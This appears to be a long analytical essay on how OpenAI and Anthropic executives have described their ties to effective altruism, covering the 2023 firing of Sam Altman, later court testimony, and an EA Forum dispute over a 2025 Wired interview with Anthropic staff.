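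Two months later, OpenAI denied that any of its directors was an effective altruist. This was riskier than Amodei's statement about his own identity, on which he is the best authority, because a single director who accepted the label would have made OpenAI's denial false.

### Trauma, tactics or disagreement

In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum proposed that people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" are showing a kind of trauma from FTX. The writer was responding to more recent remarks by two of Amodei's colleagues, but the argument covers everything prominent effective altruists had said since the collapse.

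The writer began by observing that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 stopped doing so afterward, although they held the same beliefs and did the same work. They evidently wanted to protect their reputations, but being evasive is a poor way to do that, because a person who asks about someone's ties to the movement usually knows about them already. The writer wondered why such intelligent people chose to be evasive anyway.

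The proposed answer is that they overestimated how much outsiders cared. Committed members had watched effective altruism grow within about a decade from a student philosophy club into a movement with more than $40 billion behind it, then lose over half of that money in two or three days. The movement was central to their lives, so they assumed that outsiders were also thinking about its disgrace. On this account, the people with the deepest ties feel the strongest need to deny them, and their denials are also the hardest to believe.

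The surveys support the claim that most outsiders had not noticed, but they give less support to the psychological part of the argument. In December 2022 only 13% of respondents told Rethink Priorities that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term. More engaged members were more likely to report such harm, but no more likely than others to say they would avoid associating with the movement in public. People who gave high priority to longtermist causes, which include AI risk, were less likely to say they would avoid it. The movement as a whole does not follow the pattern the theory predicts, though staff at AI labs are a small and unusual group and could still fit it.

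The writer also suggested a less dramatic explanation, which is that some people can sincerely deny being effective altruists because they privately define one as a hard-line utilitarian who ignores every other moral view. The person asking probably just means someone who goes to the conferences and posts on the forum, so the denial misleads them.

Several replies argued that people can avoid the label because they honestly disagree with the movement. One commenter had told people for years about their commitment to effective altruism, but gave it up before FTX failed because they felt its leaders had dismissed their worries about racism. They suggested that FTX had left others feeling similarly betrayed, because they suspected leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried. This fits the 2022 survey, in which far more people had lost confidence in the organizations than in the principles.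 Another commenter, who discovered the movement only after the scandal, agreed with many of its principles but had decided never to use the label in public. They thought outsiders would picture someone in tech or finance who reads long blog posts, rather than a method for choosing charities.

Others thought the motive was tactical. One wrote that more people from the movement now held real power, and that powerful people have reasons not to say everything they think. A second commenter objected that power alone cannot explain the silence, because powerful people would gladly advertise a popular label. On that view, there was a tactical reason for silence only because the label already had a bad or confusing reputation.

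Disagreement with effective altruism does not explain being vague about past ties to it. One commenter had partly stopped identifying with effective altruism after joining PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and thought the AI industry had corrupted much of the effective altruism movement. But when asked, this commenter always explained their connection to the movement and endorsed its principles.

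The original post called for similar candor from Anthropic and included sample answers for its staff. In one, the speaker admits to several years of involvement in effective altruism, expresses sympathy for its core ideas and says that Anthropic's work is quite distinct from them. Amodei had expressed the same sympathy on Hard Fork nearly two years earlier. If he had also mentioned his own involvement, critics would have had little left to expose.

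## OpenAI and effective altruism since the November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI denied that its directors were effective altruists shortly before two directors with long-standing ties to the movement helped fire its chief executive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "None of our board members are effective altruists". Semafor dated the statement to September 2023, but VentureBeat's article mentions "last week's" OpenAI developer conference, held on 6 November, so the article probably came out only days before the firing on 17 November. OpenAI may have given the same answer twice.

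### Checking the denial against the directors' records

The spokesperson added that OpenAI's non-employee directors dealt with the effective altruism movement on AI safety topics or "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group." Those directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The other three directors were Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

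The first sentence is hard to refute, because no director is known to have used the label at the time. The addition is easier to check, and "not closely involved" does not fit McCauley. She was a trustee of Effective Ventures, whose work went well beyond AI. According to Semafor, William MacAskill had named her earlier in 2023 as one of a small group of "senior figures" in the movement.

Toner's case is less clear. She worked on AI policy at Georgetown, so OpenAI could say that her dealings with the effective altruism movement were about AI safety. But she had also worked for several of the movement's organizations, and she and McCauley both sat on the board of another, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

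The denial holds up best for D'Angelo. Semafor counted him among the directors with deep ties because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and voiced similar worries about AI. These are ties to one of the movement's donors, and many people in Silicon Valley would have similar ones. For *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, Lovely asked several long-time effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none considered him one. D'Angelo's name had never come up on the EA Forum, whereas Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24.

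Lovely calls OpenAI's denial "bullshit" because Toner and McCauley had such deep ties to effective altruism. That is a fair description of the statement as a whole, which gave a false picture of McCauley's involvement, but it is too strong for the first sentence, which may have been literally true.

The denial also applied only to the board. VentureBeat noted that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, reportedly identified with effective altruism.

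### How the firing became an "EA coup"

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications." On legal advice, it gave the public no further explanation. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the decision moments before it took effect. Some investors looked for embezzlement or harassment but found neither.

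Others soon suggested that effective altruism had motivated the firing. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* pointed out that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, were associated with the movement. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) reported that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wondered whether this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor, told Microsoft's chief executive that "effective-altruism craziness" might be responsible.

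McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who helped Altman get his job back and later became OpenAI's head of global affairs, has insisted that rogue effective altruists organized the firing.

OpenAI's spokesperson had said there were no effective altruists on the board, and Lehane later said that effective altruists on the board had carried out a coup. Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism had not changed between the two statements. The spokesperson was defending the directors and Lehane was attacking them, so each had a reason to describe those ties differently.

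Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley, the two directors with strong ties to effective altruism, lost their board seats. So did Sutskever, who lacked such ties, while D'Angelo kept his seat despite having voted against Altman. Neither ties to the movement nor the vote alone explains who lost a seat. The three directors who joined in March 2024 had no significant connection to effective altruism.

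Being labeled an effective altruist may have put Toner's board seat at risk even before Altman was fired. A commenter on *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, another EA Forum post, relayed press reports that someone had urged Sutskever to help remove effective altruists from the board, starting with Toner. One reason given was to keep the press from portraying OpenAI's leaders as "a bunch of effective altruists."

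That account is secondhand, but Sutskever later confirmed under oath that there was an effort to remove Toner. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said he had discussed her possible departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. The discussion followed an October 2023 paper by Toner, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. His testimony does not confirm that the effective altruism label was a reason for the effort to remove her.

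### The case that the board acted for EA reasons

The simplest argument is that the firing needed the votes of both directors with EA ties, Toner and McCauley. OpenAI had six directors, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were certain to object, so the other four all had to agree. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several other directors left, which gave Toner and McCauley much more weight.

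There was also a long dispute over who should fill the empty seats. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports from court documents that OpenAI considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Cotra worked there. Toner testified that Altman stalled, contributed to a deadlock over adding a safety expert, and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds instead.

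The dispute shows that Toner wanted more safety expertise on the board. Someone who distrusted effective altruism could also think she was trying to give the movement a third seat, but the evidence for that is weaker. Effective altruists had paid for much of the research on AI safety, so almost any shortlist of experts in the field would have included people with ties to the movement.

The events after the firing look more suspicious. On the weekend of 18 November, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's leadership in charge. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea, that no other director opposed it, and that Toner was the most supportive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical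 obstacles.

Toner testified that a merger with Anthropic was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The directors also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Shared ties to effective altruism may have made Toner trust Anthropic more, but there were also ordinary reasons to call Amodei, who had been a senior OpenAI researcher and ran one of the few companies that could have taken over OpenAI's work. The talks took place after the board had voted to remove Altman, so they are weak evidence of why it did.

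Critics also cite Toner's reply that weekend when OpenAI's executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy the company, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled her answering, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make AI benefit humanity, and its directors had a duty to that purpose rather than to the survival of the business, though her answer sounds fanatical to an investor. Sutskever could imagine an extreme situation in which Toner would be right, but he was sure this was not one.

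### The case that the board acted over honesty

The biggest problem for the theory of an EA coup is that the board could not have fired Altman without both Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom is known as an effective altruist. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," and he thought Altman should be fired. An independent director, who Sutskever believed was most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. Most of them came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who is not known as an effective altruist either.

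Semafor described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to effective altruism. Lovely objects that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking would also count as sympathizers by this standard, because both worried about very intelligent machines. Altman would count too, since in 2023 he, Sutskever, D'Angelo and Murati all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because people on both sides of the dispute had endorsed this belief, it cannot by itself explain why the board fired Altman.

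McCauley's deposition gives the most detailed list of the board's complaints. She was asked about six incidents and agreed that each had contributed to the decision. Several involved a safety board that reviewed new models before release.

| Complaint against Altman | About honesty or disclosure | About safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
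| Said the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had not approved them all | Yes | Yes |
| Did not disclose that a GPT-4 test in India had skipped safety review | Yes | Yes |
| Did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Yes | Indirectly |
| Falsely said McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Yes | No |
| Falsely said the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

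Five of the six complaints are about what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them, and at least four are about safety, so some are about both. Directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a candor problem and a safety problem. The usual question of whether the board acted over candor or safety is therefore a false choice.

McCauley was answering leading questions from a lawyer, and some of the complaints are disputed. Sutskever admitted that he knew about the GPT-4 Turbo incident only from Murati and had not checked with the head of legal affairs. He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced. Field and Lopatto report that neither Altman nor Brockman got to tell their side before the vote. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she wanted Altman back and testified that the board's process could not be trusted.

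These are good reasons to think the board handled the firing badly, but they aren't evidence that effective altruism was the motive. The movement's ideas may well have made Toner and McCauley care more about safety oversight and therefore take Altman's alleged dishonesty more seriously. However, two directors without that background reached the same decision, and one of them had been thinking about it for a year.

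### What Toner and McCauley have said since

In May 2024 the two former directors wrote in The Economist about the lessons of OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. They argued that AI needs effective regulation and that events since they left were a bad sign for self-governance, citing Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. In *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Kachwala (2024) reports that OpenAI's new board replied that it agreed about regulation and was already talking to governments.

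Jaan Tallinn, who had funded both the movement and Anthropic, drew a similar lesson during the crisis, telling Semafor that it highlighted "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". His phrase lends some support to people who blame the movement, since he was one of its most prominent backers. But it describes OpenAI's structure poorly, because OpenAI was a nonprofit from the start, more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant.

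Both former directors explained their decision again in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In recorded testimony, Toner said that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor had led to the firing, rather than any one act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

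McCauley described "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" that had spread as employees copied Altman. She also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board could really oversee the company when the stakes for safety were about to rise. In her account, safety was part of the motive because it made an honest chief executive necessary.

Toner and McCauley's testimony that the firing was about Altman's honesty is credible, although they have an obvious interest in presenting it that way. It matches the board's announcement on the day and Sutskever's memo, which he wrote before anyone knew how the firing would turn out. Altman rejects their description of him. When asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

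### How OpenAI's lawyers used the connection

OpenAI's most revealing recent treatment of effective altruism was its lawyer Sarah Eddy's questioning of Sutskever in October 2025. Eddy asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Holden Karnofsky was associated with it and married to Daniela Amodei, and whether the Amodeis ran Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed most of this but said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. His lawyer objected that the questions were a waste of time.

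Eddy then asked about Toner's paper and the merger talks. The questions suggest a theory that Toner was loyal to a competitor, but Eddy did not state it, and the links she listed do not prove it. Two of those links also involved OpenAI, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy and given Karnofsky a board seat.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had played down Toner's ties to effective altruism. The change makes sense as advocacy, because in 2023 Toner helped govern OpenAI, and questions about her ties were also questions about the company. By 2025 she was a witness whose account of Altman was useful to Musk.

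An advisory jury sided with OpenAI against Musk, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case concerned what OpenAI's leaders owed to Musk and to the nonprofit mission he had funded, so the verdict did not settle why the board fired Altman.

### What the label meant for OpenAI's staff

It is harder to show that the effective altruism label hurt ordinary employees. The best-known case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked for FTX's philanthropic fund before he joined OpenAI's safety team. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he gave his account two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

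Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He shared it with some directors and received a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He said this referred to a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI said it had not fired him over his security concerns and disputed other parts of his account.

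Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal, a company lawyer asked him whether he and the safety team were loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing during the board crisis. He had not signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. If his account is accurate, OpenAI's management suspected the safety team of disloyalty. But he blamed his dismissal mainly on the security memo, not on effective altruism. His ties to the movement, his warnings about security and his refusal to sign the letter could each have made managers wary, and one case is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

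Other safety staff also gave different reasons for leaving. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he publicly complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety and his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He could have made that complaint with or without a connection to effective altruism. Sutskever, who left the same month, testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

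People who worry about advanced AI can also attract scorn without any connection to effective altruism. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's policy and "AGI readiness" teams, testified for Musk's side at the trial. Lopatto wrote on the live blog that she had trouble taking Campbell seriously, and that OpenAI disbanded the readiness team in 2024 as it became clear to everyone but "AI cultists" that artificial general intelligence was impossible. This is a journalist's opinion, not OpenAI's, and AI's progress since has made it look much worse. But because of scorn like this, a safety researcher who complains of hostility may not be able to tell whether it is a reaction to effective altruism or to concern about advanced AI.

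### Open criticism and milder distancing

News reports have quoted Altman as calling effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement." This is harsher than anything Dario Amodei said on Hard Fork, where he declined the label but expressed sympathy for the movement. It is also more straightforward than the OpenAI spokesperson's denial, because it does not mislead anyone about OpenAI's past. Altman can consider the movement badly flawed and still admit that OpenAI took its money and put its members on the board.

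Altman has not always mentioned effective altruism when he could have. Looking back on the crisis in a January 2025 essay, he wrote that it had taught him the importance of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". This could be a criticism of the old board's links to the movement, or equally of the inexperience that Sutskever described.

Altman also had less to lose than Amodei from criticizing effective altruism openly. By 2024 OpenAI had no directors with strong ties to the movement. If Amodei had called it incredibly flawed, he would have been criticizing many of his own senior staff and a movement his brother-in-law had helped to build.

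## The 2025 Wired interview and the dispute over Anthropic's candor

In March 2025 Wired published an article about Anthropic with a short passage on effective altruism. The journalist noted that many of the company's early investors had links to the movement and asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about it. "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," she said. "I don't identify with that terminology." She added that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term."

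After her answer, the journalist noted that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's most prominent grantmakers and had joined Anthropic that January. Amanda Askell, an early employee and the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, also played down the connection. She said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything."

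Many effective altruists found these answers absurd. On 30 March an EA Forum user called burner2 collected the evidence against them in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025), which drew 88 comments. The thread contains most of the arguments on both sides, but it is a poor guide to how Wired's other readers reacted, because most commenters knew the movement well and some felt insulted on its behalf.

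### What each remark claimed

"I don't identify with that terminology" is a version of "I do not identify as an effective altruist." Nobody in the thread offered evidence that Amodei was using the label around 2025, and even one of her harshest critics granted that this part was "true at least now."

"I'm not the expert" is a claim about knowledge, so it does not match any of the four usual denials. Taken literally, it is hard to fault, since "the expert" could well be her husband, and one commenter warned against assuming that people are experts on a subject because they married one. But people usually say "I'm not the expert" to suggest that they know little, and Amodei knew a good deal. Her 2017 wedding page defined effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out "how to benefit others as much as possible," which is close to the definition William MacAskill published two years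 later. On a Future of Life podcast, she also described her brother Dario as "a very early GiveWell fan."

The harsh critic thought Amodei would easily beat him in a quiz on effective altruism, and could see the remark only as a lie. *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* similarly called it "comically misleading" to disclaim even knowledge of the movement. It is fair to call the remark misleading but harder to justify calling it a lie, since Amodei did not say that she knew nothing about effective altruism, and a person can know a subject well without being an expert on it.

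Her remark that the term was outdated has some support, since nearly a third of the community members surveyed a year after FTX failed had stopped using it. But "unpopular" would have been easier to defend than "outdated," because the movement's largest organizations still used the name. The Centre for Effective Altruism had recently written about building up the brand, and its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, was a trustee of the body that elects members of Anthropic's board.

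Whether Askell's remark was accurate depends on what she meant by a "theme." If she meant "this company is not an EA organization", in the sense that effective altruism is not its stated purpose, Anthropic's public descriptions of itself support her. If she meant that Anthropic has little to do with effective altruism, she was wrong. In a reply to a critic, burner2 explained why an uninformed reader would take her the second way, picturing a company like Google, where someone might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Saying that she had "definitely" met some effective altruists encourages that picture, because people rarely say this about a group they work with every day.

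Askell's answer was about the company, and she did not deny being an effective altruist herself. One commenter doubted that she was trying to distance herself personally, pointing out that her website still mentioned her pledge and that her doctoral thesis was about how ethics should deal with infinities, a problem that interests many longtermists. Critics who cite her pledge or her former marriage to MacAskill are mostly responding to a claim she did not make.

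### The argument for dishonesty

After listing Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, burner2 conceded that it was "perfectly fine" for Daniela and Dario Amodei not to identify with the movement, and that Anthropic did not need to call itself an EA organization. But burner2 complained that Amodei and Askell had dishonestly suggested the ties were weak when they were strong.

Much of the evidence for strong ties was old, including Dario Amodei's pledge, the house he shared with Karnofsky and the company's first investors. A defender could accept all of this and argue that Anthropic had since moved away from effective altruism. More recent evidence matters more for judging a statement made in 2025, but its quality varies.

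Anthropic had hired a "model welfare lead" to study whether AI systems might have interests of their own. Burner2 wrote that few people outside effective altruism discuss this question. That suggests a link between Anthropic and the movement, but a company can share a movement's unusual interest without belonging to it. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares is also only suggestive, because rich people outside the movement make similar promises and the size of a gift does not show how the donor will choose recipients.

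Anthropic's first listed value was to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run." This is better evidence, since it combines the movement's concern with doing the most good and longtermism's concern with the distant future. It shows that Anthropic as a company had adopted similar ideas, whatever its staff called themselves.

Burner2 gave no count of the employees with ties to the movement, but a commenter who claimed to work at Anthropic offered some support for the claim that there were many. The commenter identified as an effective altruist, reported knowing many colleagues who did too, and described the company as "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than the movement's own organizations. The commenter also called the Wired quotes "pretty misleading" in isolation, said they would not have made those statements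 themselves, and wished Anthropic's communications were less evasive.

Nobody in the thread confirmed where this commenter worked, and the commenter said they had no special insight into the founders' views. The testimony is still useful because it comes from someone who otherwise defended the company. The commenter thought many of the critics were uncharitable, arguing that almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched their public statements for the most damning ones.

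Burner2 inferred from the two answers that Anthropic had apparently made a "communications decision" to distance itself from effective altruism, probably because of the movement's bad reputation in some circles. The evidence for this is thin, since the two colleagues could have given similar answers in one article either because a press officer advised it or because they thought alike. Burner2 cited no instruction to staff and no account from anyone who had seen one.

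Commenters disagreed about how strong a motive Anthropic had to play down its ties to effective altruism. One thought its evasiveness only helped a few bad-faith critics, since hardly anyone else outside the movement cared. Another replied that many people in AI blame the movement for Sam Altman's firing. If that is true, Anthropic had a motive, but that is not evidence that it acted deliberately.

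### The trust as evidence of a tie

The post's strongest recent evidence concerns Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees hold no shares in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five seats and the power to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Burner2 listed three trustees in March 2025, all with connections to effective altruism.

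| Trustee | Time on the trust | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Since 2023 | Former managing director of GiveWell, speaker at several EA conferences, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has long supported |
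| Richard Fontaine | Joined after March 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist |

Robinson's connection to effective altruism is beyond dispute, and Shah's is nearly as clear. Lorenzo Buonanno, who defended Anthropic in the thread, objected to including Bahl. He wrote that she had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed, and that a charity does not become Catholic by accepting money from Catholic donors. He then conceded that the link was stronger than he had thought, because Open Philanthropy appeared to have been Evidence Action's main funder for many years. Bahl had a close working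 relationship with the movement, but that does not show she belonged to it.

The trustees are better evidence than the company's early investors, because a company has more choice over its overseers than over its funders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic picked the first trustees and that serving trustees choose later ones. Shah, Robinson and Bahl had all served since the trust began in 2023. So in the year after FTX failed, when effective altruism's reputation was at its worst, Anthropic gave people close to the movement a say in who would govern the company.

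Burner2 overstated the trust's power by describing it as a veto over the company. The trustees choose directors, and the directors oversee the company. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Robinson and Bahl were leaving, Shah credited them with helping to appoint two technology executives, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, to the board. The trustees' backgrounds are good evidence of whom Anthropic trusted, but they did not lead to a board full of effective altruists.

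The trust's membership has changed a great deal since the Wired article. By late October 2026 its members were Shah, who chairs it, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat empty, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026). Cuéllar had left that seat to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Shah is now the only trustee who has worked for one of the movement's main organizations, so any claim that the trust's membership is a current tie to the movement rests mostly on him.

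Anthropic's growth could explain the turnover without any further distancing. The company had come to deal with governments and affect whole economies, and the new trustees have experience of both. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that the trust needed people who understood competition between nations. Sitting trustees also choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company does not make these decisions alone.

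The departure announcement also gave Robinson's title as head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and included his praise for Anthropic's leaders. A company trying to hide the connection would probably have left that out. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." That description fits its current members better than it fits the three who served in March 2025.

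### The case for the two women

Buonanno argued that the critics were confusing two meanings of effective altruism. One is identifying with a particular social community, and the other is wanting to do good and caring about other people. In his view, Amodei and Askell had denied only the first, and had done so honestly. He saw no public evidence that either of them secretly identified with the community, went to its parties or drew most of her friends from it.

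He then went through burner2's list. Dario Amodei's pledge, blog post, shared house and advisory work were more than ten years old, he wrote, and dated from when effective altruism was very different. That would make Daniela Amodei's word "outdated" quite apt. Askell's pledge was also more than ten years old, and giving to charity is not unique to the movement. The 46th person to sign had since rejected effective altruism and said it had become too stupid for him.

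His dates are only partly right. The pledges and the blog post were about 15 years old, but Dario Amodei was still advising Open Philanthropy and living with Karnofsky in March 2017, eight years before the article. The trust, Karnofsky's job and the employees who identified as effective altruists were all current. The example of the 46th signer only partly supports the defense, because it shows that a signer can leave the movement but not forget what it is. Another commenter noticed that the man had cited his signature as proof that he understood effective altruism.

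Buonanno's better argument was that the disputed quotations should be read in context. They total 44 words, and the article had just discussed the early investors. It then mentioned Karnofsky and MacAskill and said that many others at the company remained engaged with effective altruism. A reader of the whole passage would know that Anthropic had ties to the movement, and would learn from the quotations that it was not an "EA company." A full history of those ties would have taken far more than two paragraphs.

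Burner2 answered that the journalist had supplied the context to show a connection that Amodei and Askell were playing down. This seems right. The context kept Wired's readers from being badly misled, but it does not make the two women more forthcoming, since they could not count on the journalist to correct the impression they gave.

Nobody outside the interview knows exactly what the journalist asked or what else the women said. Askell's answer was reasonable if the question was whether Anthropic is an effective altruist company, but evasive if it was whether effective altruism had influenced Anthropic. Journalists routinely print one sentence from a long answer, so either woman may have said something franker that Wired left out, though neither is known to have complained that it did.

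Several commenters thought that burner2 had made far too much of one interview. One wrote that people often express themselves badly when speaking off the cuff, and that several similar statements from Amodei would look much more like dishonesty. The same commenter objected that the title's phrase "not being consistently candid" implies a pattern, which the post did not show. Someone else explained that the phrase was a joke about the OpenAI board's statement on Altman, but burner2 made the same accusation seriously in the text.

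The objection is valid but limited. The other prominent answer from an Anthropic founder came from Dario Amodei, who admitted on Hard Fork in 2023 to being "very sympathetic" to much of effective altruism. The two interviews show that Anthropic's leaders were more candid at some times than at others, which matches the literal title of burner2's post but is much less than the post implies. Daniela Amodei changed her wording in 2026.

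A related defense is that an executive cannot safely give a full answer to a hostile question, because any admission may become the headline. One commenter compared a company that employs many Mormons with one that calls itself a Mormon company. Once an executive says that a movement's values guide the business, outsiders will treat the company as part of the movement. The comparison is a good defense of Askell's refusal to make effective altruism a theme of Anthropic, but an executive in the first kind of company could still admit that many of its employees were Mormon.

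The need to be brief does not explain the answers either. Burner2 suggested that Anthropic's leaders could say, "yes, many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles," which is ten words long, compared with the 24 Amodei used. The commenter who made the Mormon comparison agreed that Amodei should ideally have been clear about her own relationship with the movement before changing the subject.

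### Whether a wedding page is fair evidence

The sharpest disagreement in the thread was over whether a critic should have quoted the Amodei–Karnofsky wedding page. A commenter who hires for effective altruist organizations called it a low blow that would seem strange in any circle he knew. He thought some people, such as Donald Trump, are so powerful that everything about them is fair game, but he did not count Daniela Amodei among them. He also said that a fair number of candidates had turned down leadership jobs in effective altruism because they didn't want their personal lives discussed on the EA Forum.

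Others replied that critics were comparing what she told a magazine with what she had written earlier on the same subject, not criticizing her marriage. One commenter proposed that the more powerful a speaker is, the stronger the public's claim to know about their private statements on matters of public interest. He thought an AI executive's view of effective altruism was such a matter. He also doubted that a wedding website is very private, since it may have hundreds of readers and nobody asks them to keep it secret.

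That rule is sensible. It lets critics quote a line about effective altruism but not search the rest of the page for embarrassing details. The harm to recruitment is real, but it is a better reason to treat ordinary staff gently than to exempt the president of a leading AI company.

The critic gave the wrong date when he first cited the page, and corrected it after another reader pointed out that the page was from October 2017. The page is strong evidence that Amodei knew what effective altruism was, so it counts against her statement "I'm not the expert." But because it is from 2017, it has almost no bearing on whether she identified with the movement in 2025.

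### From candor to trust

Burner2's most serious conclusion was that the interview gave reason to doubt Anthropic's honesty on more important matters. The company has a reputation as the most careful of the leading AI developers, but outsiders cannot check most of what happens inside it and have to rely on what its leaders say about dangerous systems. If those leaders are not fully honest about something as harmless and easy to verify as their ties to a philosophical movement, the argument goes, they may not be honest about those systems either.

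Lukas Gloor, another commenter, argued this more strongly. He had some sympathy for Anthropic and thought effective altruists often ignored the difficult choices its leaders faced. But he reasoned that anyone fit to resist the temptations of great power should find it comparatively easy not to distort the truth in an interview. The quotes made him think Anthropic's leaders probably lacked the integrity their position required.

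A commenter, Jason, replied that almost every executive of a large corporation talks this way in public, so he learned nothing new about Anthropic from the interview. When challenged, he added that this did not make it acceptable. He worried more that people had expected a commitment to effective altruism to protect executives against the temptations of money and power. He said the FTX fraud, which involved several effective altruists, should have ended that belief. He thought good intentions were more like a flu shot than the measles vaccine, which lets people stop thinking about the disease. Gloor said the point gave him pause.

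The disagreement depends on how often honest executives are evasive. In an invented example, 95% of executives who would lie in a crisis would dodge a question like Wired's, and so would 90% of those who would tell the truth in a crisis. Someone who thought an executive had a 50% chance of lying in a crisis should raise that to only about 51% after seeing a dodge. If just 30% of the honest executives would dodge the question, the chance should rise to 76%. Nobody has measured the real percentages.

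Jason is probably right that evasive answers are very common, so the interview is weak evidence about how Anthropic would behave in an emergency. It is still some evidence, because Dario Amodei's answer on Hard Fork shows that an Anthropic executive under much the same pressures could decline the label and still admit to sympathy with the ideas. But a dodge that any reader can expose with a quick search looks more like clumsiness than practiced deceit. How Anthropic treats its written safety commitments is much better evidence of whether to trust it on safety.

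Jason also gave a reason for candor that does not depend on judging anyone's character. Effective altruists fund and staff many of the groups that advise governments on AI, and some of them hope that Anthropic's wealthy employees will pay for the movement's future work. That gives them an interest in the company's success. They might go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, or favor regulations that suit Anthropic. People who depend on donations from its employees may also hesitate to criticize the company. Officials need to know about this connection to judge the groups' advice, and they are less likely to ask about it after reading that effective altruism is an outdated term.

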